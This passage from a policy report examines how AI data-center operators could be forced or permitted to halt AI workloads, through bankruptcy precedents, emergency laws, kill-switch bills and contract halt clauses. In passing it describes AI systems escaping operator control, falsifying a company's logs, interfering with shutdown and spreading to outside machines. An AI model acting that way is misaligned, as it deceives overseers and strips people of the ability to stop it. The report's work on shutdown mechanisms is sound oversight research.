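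Many of Celsius's machines later ran elsewhere. In January 2024, its mining assets passed to the newly formed Ionic Digital. Ionic says it had about 127,800 machines at that date, and that roughly 65,800 were active, more than half of those at other companies' sites. Core had also settled its dispute with Celsius by selling it an unfinished mining site in Ward County for $45 million, partly in cash. Nscale now rents that site.

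Core kept operating throughout its own bankruptcy and emerged in January 2024. One of its equipment lenders, NYDIG, negotiated a deal, which the court approved, to take back 27,403 machines held as collateral and settle a debt of about $38.6 million.

#### Whinstone and Rhodium

Whinstone, a subsidiary of the mining company Riot Platforms, hosted machines for Rhodium at Rockdale, Texas. Rhodium used about 125 MW there, enough for some 38,000 machines at 3.25 kW each. Whinstone sued in May 2023, claiming more than $26 million in unpaid fees. In late November it declared the contracts terminated and cut the power.

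Rhodium soon obtained an emergency court order, and Whinstone had to restore service within weeks. The contract dispute continued in arbitration until August 2024, when Rhodium filed for bankruptcy. The automatic stay in bankruptcy then prevented Whinstone from acting on its claim that the contracts had ended. In December 2024, the bankruptcy judge ruled that Rhodium had the right to keep its hosting contract.

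Riot bought Rhodium out in the spring of 2025 for about $185 million in cash, stock and a returned deposit. The payment covered Rhodium's property at Rockdale and ended its right to the power there. Whinstone had switched off the machines quickly, but removing the tenant for good took almost two years and this payment.

This is the most relevant of the three cases for a voluntary AI halt, because the host acted on its own reading of the contract and a court quickly reversed the host's action. A neocloud would have even more reason to sue, since its machines usually earn far more per megawatt. But Whinstone was pursuing a commercial claim, and a court might treat a host that cut the power to comply with a government order more favorably.

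#### NYDIG and Iris Energy

Iris Energy, now the neocloud IREN, had put its machines in borrowing subsidiaries much like those CoreWeave uses. Two of these subsidiaries owed NYDIG more than $100 million, and NYDIG had no general claim on the parent company. In November 2022 Iris reported that the machines were earning about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were $7 million a month. NYDIG declared a default and demanded full repayment.

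Iris, rather than NYDIG, switched the machines off when it stopped hosting its own subsidiaries about two weeks after the default notice. The machines provided 3.6 exahashes per second of mining power, equivalent to about 36,000 machines of a model common at the time. In February 2023, three months after the default notice, a court in British Columbia appointed the accounting firm PwC as receiver to take control of the two subsidiaries' assets for their creditors. Iris settled the remaining litigation for $20 million in August 2024.

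Iris lost the machines in the default but kept its buildings and power supply. Within days of the receiver's appointment, it announced that it would install new machines, using deposits it had already paid to a manufacturer, and nearly triple its remaining capacity. If a lender repossessed a neocloud's chips during a halt, the neocloud could try to replace them in the same way, unless the halt also covered new equipment.

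One person could lift most of these bitcoin machines and plug them in elsewhere. AI clusters are much harder to move, so their lenders would be even more eager to replace the operator and leave the chips where they are.

### No large neocloud has failed yet

Nobody has tested these rights on a large neocloud. Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal blog, found that no major company focused on AI data centers had filed for Chapter 11 by May 2026. The nearest case it identified was Gresham Worldwide, a defense business affiliated with the data-center operator Hyperscale Data. A court approved Gresham's reorganization plan in August 2025, but the case shows little about what would happen to an AI cluster.

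Worry had grown by the autumn. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' concern about neoclouds that were loading up on debt, and discusses how many the market could support. Small operators may well have failed without attracting attention. Measured AI reports that CoreWeave left one large project, a planned 2 GW campus in Texas, after the developer Poolside missed its deadline for the first cluster. CoreWeave's exit did not shut down any running machines, because that cluster had not come online.

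If a large neocloud fails, its machines will probably keep running. *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) quotes an expert, McDonald, who told customers that "the assets don't go away" and that a new owner would probably charge a different price. He made an exception for a "Chapter 13" bankruptcy, but Chapter 13 is for individuals, so he presumably meant Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells off a company's property. Even then, the trustee might get more for a working cluster by selling it whole.

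A bankruptcy court can approve the sale of a data center or a fleet of GPUs free of the old lenders' claims, which usually takes 30 to 90 days, according to Compute Law Blog. Feeley expects the buyers to be financially strong companies that own their power supply and value the electricity connection more than the chips. Such a buyer might need neither a landlord nor a GPU-backed loan. A wave of bankruptcies could therefore leave fewer neoclouds to deal with, but also fewer landlords and lenders who could stop them.

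## Government orders that could compel a halt

A landlord, lessor or lender that stopped a paying neocloud on its own initiative would usually breach its contract. A government order could change that, but no American official clearly has the power to issue a general one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) examines a case in which an AI system has escaped its operator's control but is running on hardware the authorities can identify. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power quickly, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. A precautionary halt would have even less legal support.

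### Duty, permission and immunity

A law can require a company to stop machines and penalize it for refusing, permit the company to stop them, or protect it from having to pay damages for stopping them. A law may do only some of these things. For example, Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, also shields them when they remove material they consider objectionable, but it doesn't require them to remove anything.

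Contract law's illegality excuse gives some protection to a company that obeys a government order, even without an immunity clause. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a lessor that fails to deliver chips because it obeyed an order in good faith is excused even if a court later finds the order invalid. A temporary order normally suspends the obligation rather than ending the contract.

This excuse is weaker than immunity because the company may have to prove it in a lawsuit, and it covers only what the order required. If a landlord is ordered to stop one model and cuts power to the whole hall, a hospital group with servers there could argue that the landlord should have switched off only the racks running that model. An immunity clause could protect the landlord from that claim too.

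After American states closed shops and restaurants in 2020, most courts that considered the question held that tenants still owed rent. The clothing chain Gap lost such a case in New York. But a bankruptcy judge cut an Illinois restaurant's rent by about three-quarters for the closure period, because its lease excused both sides from obligations that government orders prevented them from meeting. A neocloud's costs during a halt could likewise depend on the wording of its lease.

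### Federal powers that already exist

A president can't halt an industry without a law that allows it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do so. Four existing sets of powers come closest to allowing a halt.

| Power | Whom it binds | Trigger | Speed | Protection for those who obey |
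|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Same day | Broad, for good-faith compliance |
| Export controls | Exporters, and Americans who support certain foreign uses | An export or a prohibited foreign use | Same day, by letter | No general immunity |
| Defense Production Act | Businesses that can supply what defense needs | A finding that the order promotes national defense | Days to weeks | Broad, even if the order is invalid |
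| Emergency electricity orders | Mainly power companies | A grid emergency | Hours to days | Limited |

#### Emergency economic powers

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. The President can then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, including some bank payments.

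Nebius is a Dutch company and Nscale is British, so their American property would meet the foreign-interest requirement. CoreWeave is American, but the Treasury defines an interest very broadly, so a Japanese bank's share of a loan secured on CoreWeave's chips might be enough.

The foreign threat is harder to show. An American company that trains a dangerous model in Texas for American customers doesn't obviously present one, though the President might point to the risk that a foreign government would steal the model. Courts rarely question a declaration of emergency, but they limit the powers it gives the President. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs.

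According to the text of IEEPA on Justia, obeying an order issued under the act is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation the order overrides, and courts may not hold anyone liable for acting in good faith in connection with the order. A landlord that cut off a neocloud on the Treasury's instructions would therefore face little legal risk.

In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to order American companies to stop distributing or hosting the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Federal judges blocked the order within about three months, partly because IEEPA doesn't let the President restrict the exchange of "informational materials". A chatbot's output might fall under the same exception.

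After the attempt to use IEEPA failed, Congress passed a statute in 2024 that made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok went offline hours before the deadline in January 2025. It returned within a day, after Trump promised not to penalize its suppliers, but Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores for almost four weeks, until the attorney general gave them written assurances. This episode is the best evidence that large American intermediaries would obey a clear legal duty to stop serving even a very popular customer.

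#### Export controls

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology leave the country, or when someone in the country releases controlled technology to a foreign national. They don't apply to an American neocloud that runs its chips for an American customer. Renting those chips to a customer abroad generally isn't an export either, although the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 guidance that training a model for certain Chinese military users may require a license. The House passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend the controls to remote use.

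The Commerce Department can act quickly within these limits. In August 2022 it sent NVIDIA a letter that immediately required a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Such decisions are also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted them from most ordinary judicial review.

During a halt, export controls would be most useful for keeping hardware in the country. If a neocloud obeyed a halt order and then defaulted, the Commerce Department could stop its lessor from shipping the repossessed chips to a country where the halt didn't apply.

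#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is the only one of these laws that clearly reaches domestic computing. It lets the President put defense orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents mostly use these powers to get something made, such as ventilators in 2020, but the Commerce Department's rules also allow directives that stop production of an item or prohibit the use of particular facilities.

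The United States once used similar powers to halt an industry. In October 1942 the War Production Board gave gold mines it considered nonessential seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to close. The board hoped the miners and their equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. It lifted the order in 1945.

CoreWeave's lawyers could point out that the Board wanted the miners for other work, whereas an AI halt would leave the chips idle. The President must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. AI chips might meet that test, but a judge could reasonably ask how switching them off would relieve a shortage. Willful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. CoreWeave earned about $40 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so its executives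 would worry more about prison than the fine. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

The Act protects companies that obey an order, even if a court later finds it invalid. Under the text on govinfo, nobody is liable for an act or failure to act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance". Lawyers disagree about how far this protection extends. *Defending the Producers* argues, contrary to some other readings, that it should cover injuries caused by products a company was forced to make. In contract cases the protection can be broad. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines because the military wanted its own orders filled first. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse the delays even where officials had only made informal requests.

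The DPA also has a provision on voluntary agreements that suits a voluntary halt better. It lets the government approve a plan that competing companies make together for national defense (United States Code, 2023). Companies that follow the plan have a defense to antitrust claims, and to breach of contract claims if the breach was mainly caused by carrying out the plan in an emergency. Medical suppliers used such an agreement to coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement among landlords, lenders and neoclouds would let them pause AI work in an emergency with some immunity, but wouldn't require them to. The government would have to approve it in advance, after finding that a threat to national defense justified it, and lawyers would argue over whether Congress meant the provision to cover a shutdown.

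#### Electricity

Emergency electricity law is mostly meant to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines in a war or emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* describes how the department used it to keep the Campbell plant in Michigan open after state and federal regulators had found the plant unnecessary. Officials have evidently been willing to stretch this power, but using it to disconnect a customer would reverse its purpose. A separate section allows emergency orders to protect the grid from attack, which might cover an AI system that was attacking the grid but not one that was dangerous in other ways.

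A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires sites that draw at least 75 MW and connect to the grid after 2025 to install equipment that lets the grid operator reduce their demand when it has to cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout. The law would cover a new Texas campus the size of Ellendale, but probably not CoreWeave's existing site at Denton, and certainly not a 2 MW site. The operator can make these cuts only during an electricity shortage, so the state couldn't use them to enforce an AI halt without new legislation.

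A data center can also run on backup power without the grid. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which this happened, and they call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best. They rank it as the last of six steps, after shutdown by the data center's operator and forced disconnection from the internet, which might involve the colocation landlord. In one of their scenarios, a medium-sized company in rented colocation space runs an AI agent that falsifies the company's logs, and the original developer has no control over the agent or the hardware.

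### State laws and the White House accord

Three states have passed laws regulating companies that develop the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the first, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. None appears to let an official stop a model, or to impose duties on a company for hosting, leasing or financing AI hardware. A neocloud would be covered only if it also developed a frontier model.

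NVIDIA and Google, which many neoclouds depend on, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no power to order a halt, and none of its announced commitments requires a signatory to cut off another company.

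#### California's vetoed cluster rule

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the closest any American legislature has come to a shutdown rule for neoclouds. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to adopt written procedures for identifying any customer using enough computing to train an advanced model and assessing whether the customer intended to train one. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, operators would also have needed the ability to shut down any resources used for such training.

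The bill covered clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s or 10,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, with each chip running in its fastest number format. Ellendale would easily have qualified if it had been in California, but a 2 MW site with 770 chips would not have. The duty fell on whoever operated the cluster, so a landlord that supplied only power and cooling would probably not have had to comply.

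SB 1047 required cluster operators to be able to shut down but was much less clear about who could order a shutdown. The EFF (2024), an American digital-rights group, objected in a March letter that the bill didn't explain how state officials could demand one, and warned that this invited government control over models.

### Bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security respond to a serious incident by ordering a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The company would have to preserve the model and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would verify that it had.

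The bill would reach few neoclouds. It covers only companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offer that system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. CoreWeave earns far more than that, but mostly by renting out machines. Where its customers run their own models on bare metal, CoreWeave could argue that it doesn't operate the system. Small neoclouds fall below the revenue threshold, and the bill doesn't cover landlords, lessors or lenders. The department could change these definitions by rule every year, though it would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

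The bill also allows an order only after a listed incident has occurred, so it doesn't authorize a precautionary pause in training. The listed incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

An order would be hard to delay. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $20 million a day, about half of CoreWeave's daily revenue, but only after notice and a hearing. The bill does not give immunity to companies that obey or compensation to those that lose money.

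Other bills are less relevant to neoclouds. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build in a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it quickly, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyzes prescriptions. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. His earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop construction of new data centers but wouldn't switch off existing ones.

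None of these bills looked close to passing in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Senator Mark Warner's explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Like the Chip Security Act, these bills will lapse in early January 2027 if they haven't passed.

### Other countries

#### Australia

Australia already has roughly the right kind of powers. Under amendments from 2021, its critical infrastructure law covers data storage and processing along with energy, hospitals and other sectors. If a serious cyber incident has occurred or is imminent, and the company responsible is unwilling or unable to deal with it, the home affairs minister can authorize an order requiring the company to take an action or stop one. As a last resort, the country's signals intelligence agency can disconnect computers itself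 if the prime minister and defence minister agree. An authorization lasts up to 20 days.

These orders can go to owners, operators and managed service providers, so the government could send one to a landlord as well as its tenant. The law also protects companies that comply in good faith. But it covers data centers mainly because governments and essential services use them. The incident also has to affect critical infrastructure, so a model that was attacking hospitals might qualify, but a training run would not qualify just because it worried scientists.

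#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centers directly, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The general threshold is 1 MW, which would include the 2 MW sites that American proposals miss. At a site like Ellendale, the bill would probably regulate the landlord, since the landlord operates the data center. The bill would also let ministers give directions to protect national security, and this power might be broad enough to cover a shutdown.

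A group of MPs wanted to make that power explicit. Alex Sobel's amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government, hold regular drills and, after a shutdown, investigate the cause before restarting. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have canceled the order or awarded compensation.

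Sobel's amendment applied only where an AI system had contributed to a compromise of important computer systems that posed a catastrophic risk. The AI system also had to be available to the public or to essential services, so a secret training run wouldn't have triggered the amendment.

The government rejected the idea after Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a good objection to a national ban on using a model, but a weaker one to stopping a dangerous model that is running on British machines.

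Ministers later proposed a milder measure, an October amendment to help the government investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill was nearly finished by then, and the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

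#### The European Union

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. National authorities have similar powers over AI systems that present a risk. These orders go to the companies that make, import, distribute or use AI. That excludes landlords and lenders, and it includes a neocloud only if the neocloud itself offers or uses AI systems. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't stop a European cluster from serving customers elsewhere.

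Under European product-safety law, authorities can require internet companies to block access to an online interface, if necessary through a third party, when nothing else would remove a serious risk. This might cut users off from a prohibited model, but it would not shut down the machines.

### What a workable statute would need

Colgan and colleagues criticize current American proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. A statute that could stop a neocloud through its landlord or chip owner would need to settle at least these points:

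1. **The trigger.** One named official should be able to act when serious harm is imminent, as in Australia. A precautionary pause would need a separate trigger with stricter conditions, since it interrupts lawful work on the strength of a forecast.
2. **The target.** The order should specify the model or type of work, the sites and, where possible, the racks, since a landlord can't identify them itself.
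3. **The sequence.** The neocloud and its customer should get the order first, because they can stop one workload and leave the rest alone. If they don't confirm within a few hours, the company that controls the breakers should have to act. At Ellendale the order would need to cover Applied Digital's subsidiaries as well as the parent.
4. **Preparation.** Sites above a low threshold should register an emergency contact, install separate breakers and practice a shutdown that protects the cooling system. Hospitals and other essential users would need backup capacity elsewhere.
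5. **Immunity.** The statute should protect anyone who obeys in good faith, even if a court later cancels the order. It shouldn't protect a landlord that ignores the list of racks and cuts off everyone.
6. **A standstill.** Lenders, lessors and landlords shouldn't be able to declare a default because a neocloud obeyed, so that a halt doesn't punish compliance.
7. **An end date.** The order should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the official renews it with fresh evidence, and a court should be able to review it within days.

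The government would also have to decide who bears the cost. Measured AI estimates that neoclouds take in about $12 billion a quarter, so replacing all their revenue for 30 days would cost roughly $4 billion. Covering only rent, interest and wages would cost less and still keep compliant operators solvent. Compensation would make operators less likely to resist, but a government that had to pay might hesitate to act in an emergency.

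Immunity and the standstill may be worth enacting even if Congress never agrees on a duty to stop. They would let a cautious landlord or lender support a voluntary halt without risking a ruinous lawsuit. But few landlords or lenders would probably use these protections, because they would still lose money while their competitors carried on.

### Constitutional objections

#### Due process

The Constitution normally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking its property. Under an emergency order, the government would stop a neocloud before hearing its case, and officials might act on a mistaken reading of a power meter. The neocloud's other customers might never get a hearing.

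American courts have accepted this sequence when delay is dangerous. In 1908 the Supreme Court heard a case about a Chicago cold-storage warehouse. The city had blocked the warehouse's business after it refused to hand over a customer's poultry that health inspectors said was rotten. The Court held that the chance to sue afterward was protection enough. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because the owners could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same deadline for its first review.

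Vague definitions are a more serious problem. The bill's "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a covered system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. AI systems do this fairly often in minor ways, so an official could find grounds to act against almost any large developer. A narrower definition, tied to serious harm, would be easier to defend.

#### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A halt would leave a neocloud paying for chips it couldn't use, and a three-year halt would use up half the working life CoreWeave assumes for them.

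The gold-mine owners sued after the war, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had closed the mines without taking possession of them. In 2002 the Court also rejected the argument that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe automatically required compensation. A short halt would very probably survive a claim for compensation. The risk of having to pay would grow if the government used the chips itself or kept inspectors in the data halls for years, since the Court treats physical occupation more strictly than a restriction on use.

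Lenders could raise a related objection to a standstill on debts. In 1934, the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that temporarily protected homeowners from foreclosure during the Depression. The law left the debt in place and required owners to pay a reasonable rent, which is a sensible model for a neocloud with some income.

#### Free speech

Some American courts have treated computer code as speech, and people use AI models to write, argue and read the news. An order to shut down a popular model would cut off all these uses of it at once. The danger to speech is greatest if officials can choose which model to shut down, because they could use a vague safety finding to punish a developer whose model embarrassed the government. The EFF's complaint about unclear shutdown demands in SB 1047 applies here too.

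The TikTok case is the closest precedent. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that barred companies from hosting the app, even though about 170 million Americans used it. The Court accepted that Congress was worried about China's access to users' data, a concern it found unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. The government could use the same reasoning to defend a halt based on a model's ability to attack computer networks. But TikTok's Chinese ownership mattered a great deal to the ruling, and an American developer would have a stronger claim against a halt.

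A pause in training would be easier to defend than a ban on running finished models, because the public wouldn't lose any service it already used. An order would also be easier to defend if it applied the same technical threshold to every developer. An order that named one company and cited its model's political answers would probably fail, and a landlord that received one would be wise to ask a court before cutting the power.

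## Contract clauses that would permit a halt

Landlords, lessors and lenders could agree in advance to a halt, even though no American official clearly has the power to order one today. A halt clause is a contract term that would require or permit a party to stop AI workloads when a defined authority orders it. The parties could choose a government, a treaty body or a panel of scientists as that authority. Nobody seems to have published such a clause for data-center contracts, so the design below is this report's own.

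The nearest published proposal, in Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), is for a statute. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found none in force that covers servers, chips or the power supply. The statute would let a regulator order the companies that control this infrastructure to interrupt specified AI activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would give reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire after a short period unless the regulator showed it was still necessary. Perez also wants an interruption plan, written before an AI system goes into use, that binds every party whose cooperation a stop requires. Halt clauses could make such a plan binding without a new statute.

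Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX may already include a similar clause. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but it is unclear whether the contract includes that right. If it does, SpaceX would be judging a rival AI developer by a very vague standard. Either company can also end the deal with 90 days' notice, which is slower but much easier to enforce.

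### The parts of a halt clause

The table gives one possible term for each part. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Part | Possible term | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An order from a named agency, or a vote by five of a named panel's seven members | Each party decides for itself whether a halt has begun |
| Workloads | Training above a stated amount of computing, or models that the order names | The landlord shuts down the whole hall |
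| Notice | A digitally signed order that goes to every party at once | A forged order stops a cluster, or a real one sits unread |
| Duties | Customer stops within 4 hours; neocloud confirms within 8; landlord opens listed breakers after 12 if nobody has confirmed | Each party waits for another to act |
| Proof | Server logs, meter readings and access for an inspector | Prohibited work continues under another name |
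| Payments | Rent and debt payments move back by the length of the halt, with interest | The neocloud runs out of cash because it obeyed |
| Default | Obeying is never a breach; ignoring the order always is | Lenders gain remedies against the neocloud that complied |
| Liability | No damages for acts within the order | The landlord waits for a court's approval |
| Duration | 30 days, with one extension if there is fresh evidence | Lenders treat the clause as a possible permanent shutdown |
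| Appeal | An arbitrator rules within five days; the halt continues meanwhile | A mistaken order lasts its full term |
| Passing it on | Every sublease and customer contract includes the clause | A reseller's customer keeps its right to run |

#### Trigger

If the trigger is a binding government order, the law already requires the halt, so the clause mainly protects the companies that obey. Using a panel's vote as the trigger would create a power that nobody has now. It would also let a private body stop output across competing companies, which could break antitrust law. The government could reduce that risk by approving the arrangement as a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

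#### Workloads

The clause should use categories that the parties can identify. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A ban on "dangerous AI" in a rented hall would probably shut down every rack, because the landlord couldn't tell which ones it covered. The customer could instead list its essential services and their racks when it signs, and keep the list up to date.

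The clause could also allow milder measures. The AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives suggests slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version.

#### Notice and duties

Perez warns that every additional party with the power to stop a system gives attackers another identity to fake, so anyone who receives a halt notice must be able to check who sent it and whether the sender has the authority to do so. The landlord should act last, because a sudden power cut can corrupt the logs that show what an AI system did. But the deadlines can't be long. Barnett and colleagues note that a system becomes much harder to shut down once it has spread to personal computers and other machines outside data centers.

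#### Enforcement and restarting

Every party to these contracts would lose money in a halt, so they might agree to ignore the clause, which contract law would normally allow. To prevent this, the clause should let the named authority enforce it directly and should require the authority's consent to any waiver. NVIDIA already has a comparable veto over contract amendments at the OpenAI campus in Ohio.

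The clause also needs to name someone who can certify that restarting is safe. Perez found no law or policy that specifies who can do this. In June, Anthropic trained a filter to block the security bypass that had worried officials, and its users regained access in stages.

### Why the clause must be in all four contracts

A typical cluster depends on a data center lease, a hardware lease, a loan and a customer contract. An event that excuses a party under one of these contracts may not excuse it under another. Quinn Emanuel, an American law firm, notes that different states' laws may govern the contracts for a single data center. New York courts excuse a party only if the force majeure clause specifically includes the event that prevented performance, while Delaware courts have been willing to enforce broad catch-all wording. A scientific panel's vote would probably not count as an "act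 of government" in either state.

Suppose a neocloud rents a hall of about 10 MW and collects $5 million a month from one customer. It pays:

- $1.2 million in rent
- $0.6 million for electricity
- $0.7 million for leased networking equipment and servers, on which it still owes $30 million
- $1.8 million on a $64 million loan, which it is repaying over 54 months at 11% interest

The remaining $0.7 million covers $0.4 million in wages and a small profit. A panel then declares a 30-day halt on all the customer's work. Its contract lets the customer leave after 15 days without service, and the neocloud must still spend $0.1 million on power for cooling and security.

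| | Clause only in the lease | Clause in all four contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The landlord may cut power; rent moves back 30 days | The same, but the landlord probably doesn't need to |
| Customer contract | The neocloud is in breach; the customer stops paying and may leave on day 15 | The customer stops its own jobs, and its contract lasts 30 days longer |
| Hardware lease | $0.7 million is due on time | Payment moves back 30 days, at a cost of about $0.3 million |
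| Loan | $1.8 million is due on time; the customer's departure may be a default | Payment moves back 30 days; about $0.6 million of interest accrues |
| Cash the neocloud must find that month | $3.0 million | $0.5 million |

If only the lease contained the clause, obeying a halt could ruin the neocloud. If its customer left on day 15 and its loan had the terms of CoreWeave's May 2026 loan, the lenders could declare a default immediately. When the landlord restored power on day 30, the hall would have no customer. No sensible neocloud would sign such a lease, and few lenders would finance a neocloud that did.

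With all four clauses, every payment moves back by a month, and nobody gains a right to seize anything from the neocloud. It still loses the $0.5 million it spends during the halt and about $0.9 million in extra financing costs, and its chips are a month older when it earns the delayed income.

The landlord's own loan agreement needs the clause too, since the landlord may be relying on the $1.2 million in rent to pay its mortgage. If only the neocloud's contracts had a halt clause, the default might just move to its landlord. *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes AI financing as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and staged payments, in which one failure can expose backers and insurers to losses.

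Lawyers have begun to give AI customers similar advice. *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov for Terms.Law, discusses the 19 days in June when nobody could use Anthropic's withdrawn model. It recommends a "legal interruption" term that suspends the customer's fees after a set period and eventually lets the customer leave the contract. A company that resells AI services should have the same term in its contracts with both suppliers and customers, so that it isn't liable to one for a stop the other is allowed to make. Ordinary service terms wouldn't fill this gap because their downtime credits are meant for small interruptions, as FTI Consulting's *A New Contracting Model for AI Data Centres* explains.

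### How other industries changed many contracts at once

#### The ISDA protocols

The closest model comes from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its trading partners quickly ended most of their derivatives with it, which made the failure more costly and chaotic. Regulators wanted a short pause, or stay, on ending these contracts to give them time to transfer a failing bank's contracts to a healthy company. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, wrote protocols that add this stay to existing contracts.

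A company joins the ISDA (2018) protocol by sending ISDA a standard letter. The protocol then amends all the covered agreements between that company and the others that have joined. Without the protocol, eighteen banks that all traded with each other would need 153 separate amendments, and that number grows with roughly the square of the number of companies.

The numbers suggest that regulation was what made companies join:

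- In 2014, 18 major banks signed the first protocol on the day it opened. ISDA (2014) called joining voluntary but noted that regulators had promised rules to encourage it.
- A broader 2015 version had 400 parties by November 2024, according to ISDA.
- The 2018 protocol, written for new US rules, had 33,013 parties on November 17, 2026, according to ISDA.

The 2018 figure probably counts many investment funds separately, so it overstates the number of independent decisions, but the difference is still large. The legal-news site Mondaq reported that the US rules required the largest banks to add the pause to their contracts. Joining the protocol cost $500. After the deadlines, a large bank generally couldn't make new covered trades with a client unless their old contracts also included the pause, so clients who wouldn't sign had to take their business elsewhere.

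A halt rule could work the same way by barring large banks from making new loans to any neocloud whose existing contracts lacked the clause. It would not cover private investment firms that lend to neoclouds but aren't bound by bank rules. It would also require a larger sacrifice, because the derivatives pause lasts only a day or two and payments continue. Derivatives contracts are also easier to amend, since most use ISDA's standard contract, while data-center leases vary widely.

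The protocols also show why a clause can be useful even where a law exists. Hogan Lovells (2018) explains that American statutes could already override trading partners' rights to end their contracts, but the protocol added the partners' express consent. That consent matters most abroad, where a court may not apply American law. A neocloud's landlord in another country might be free to ignore an order from Washington but still be bound by a promise in its lease.

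#### Bail-in terms in Europe

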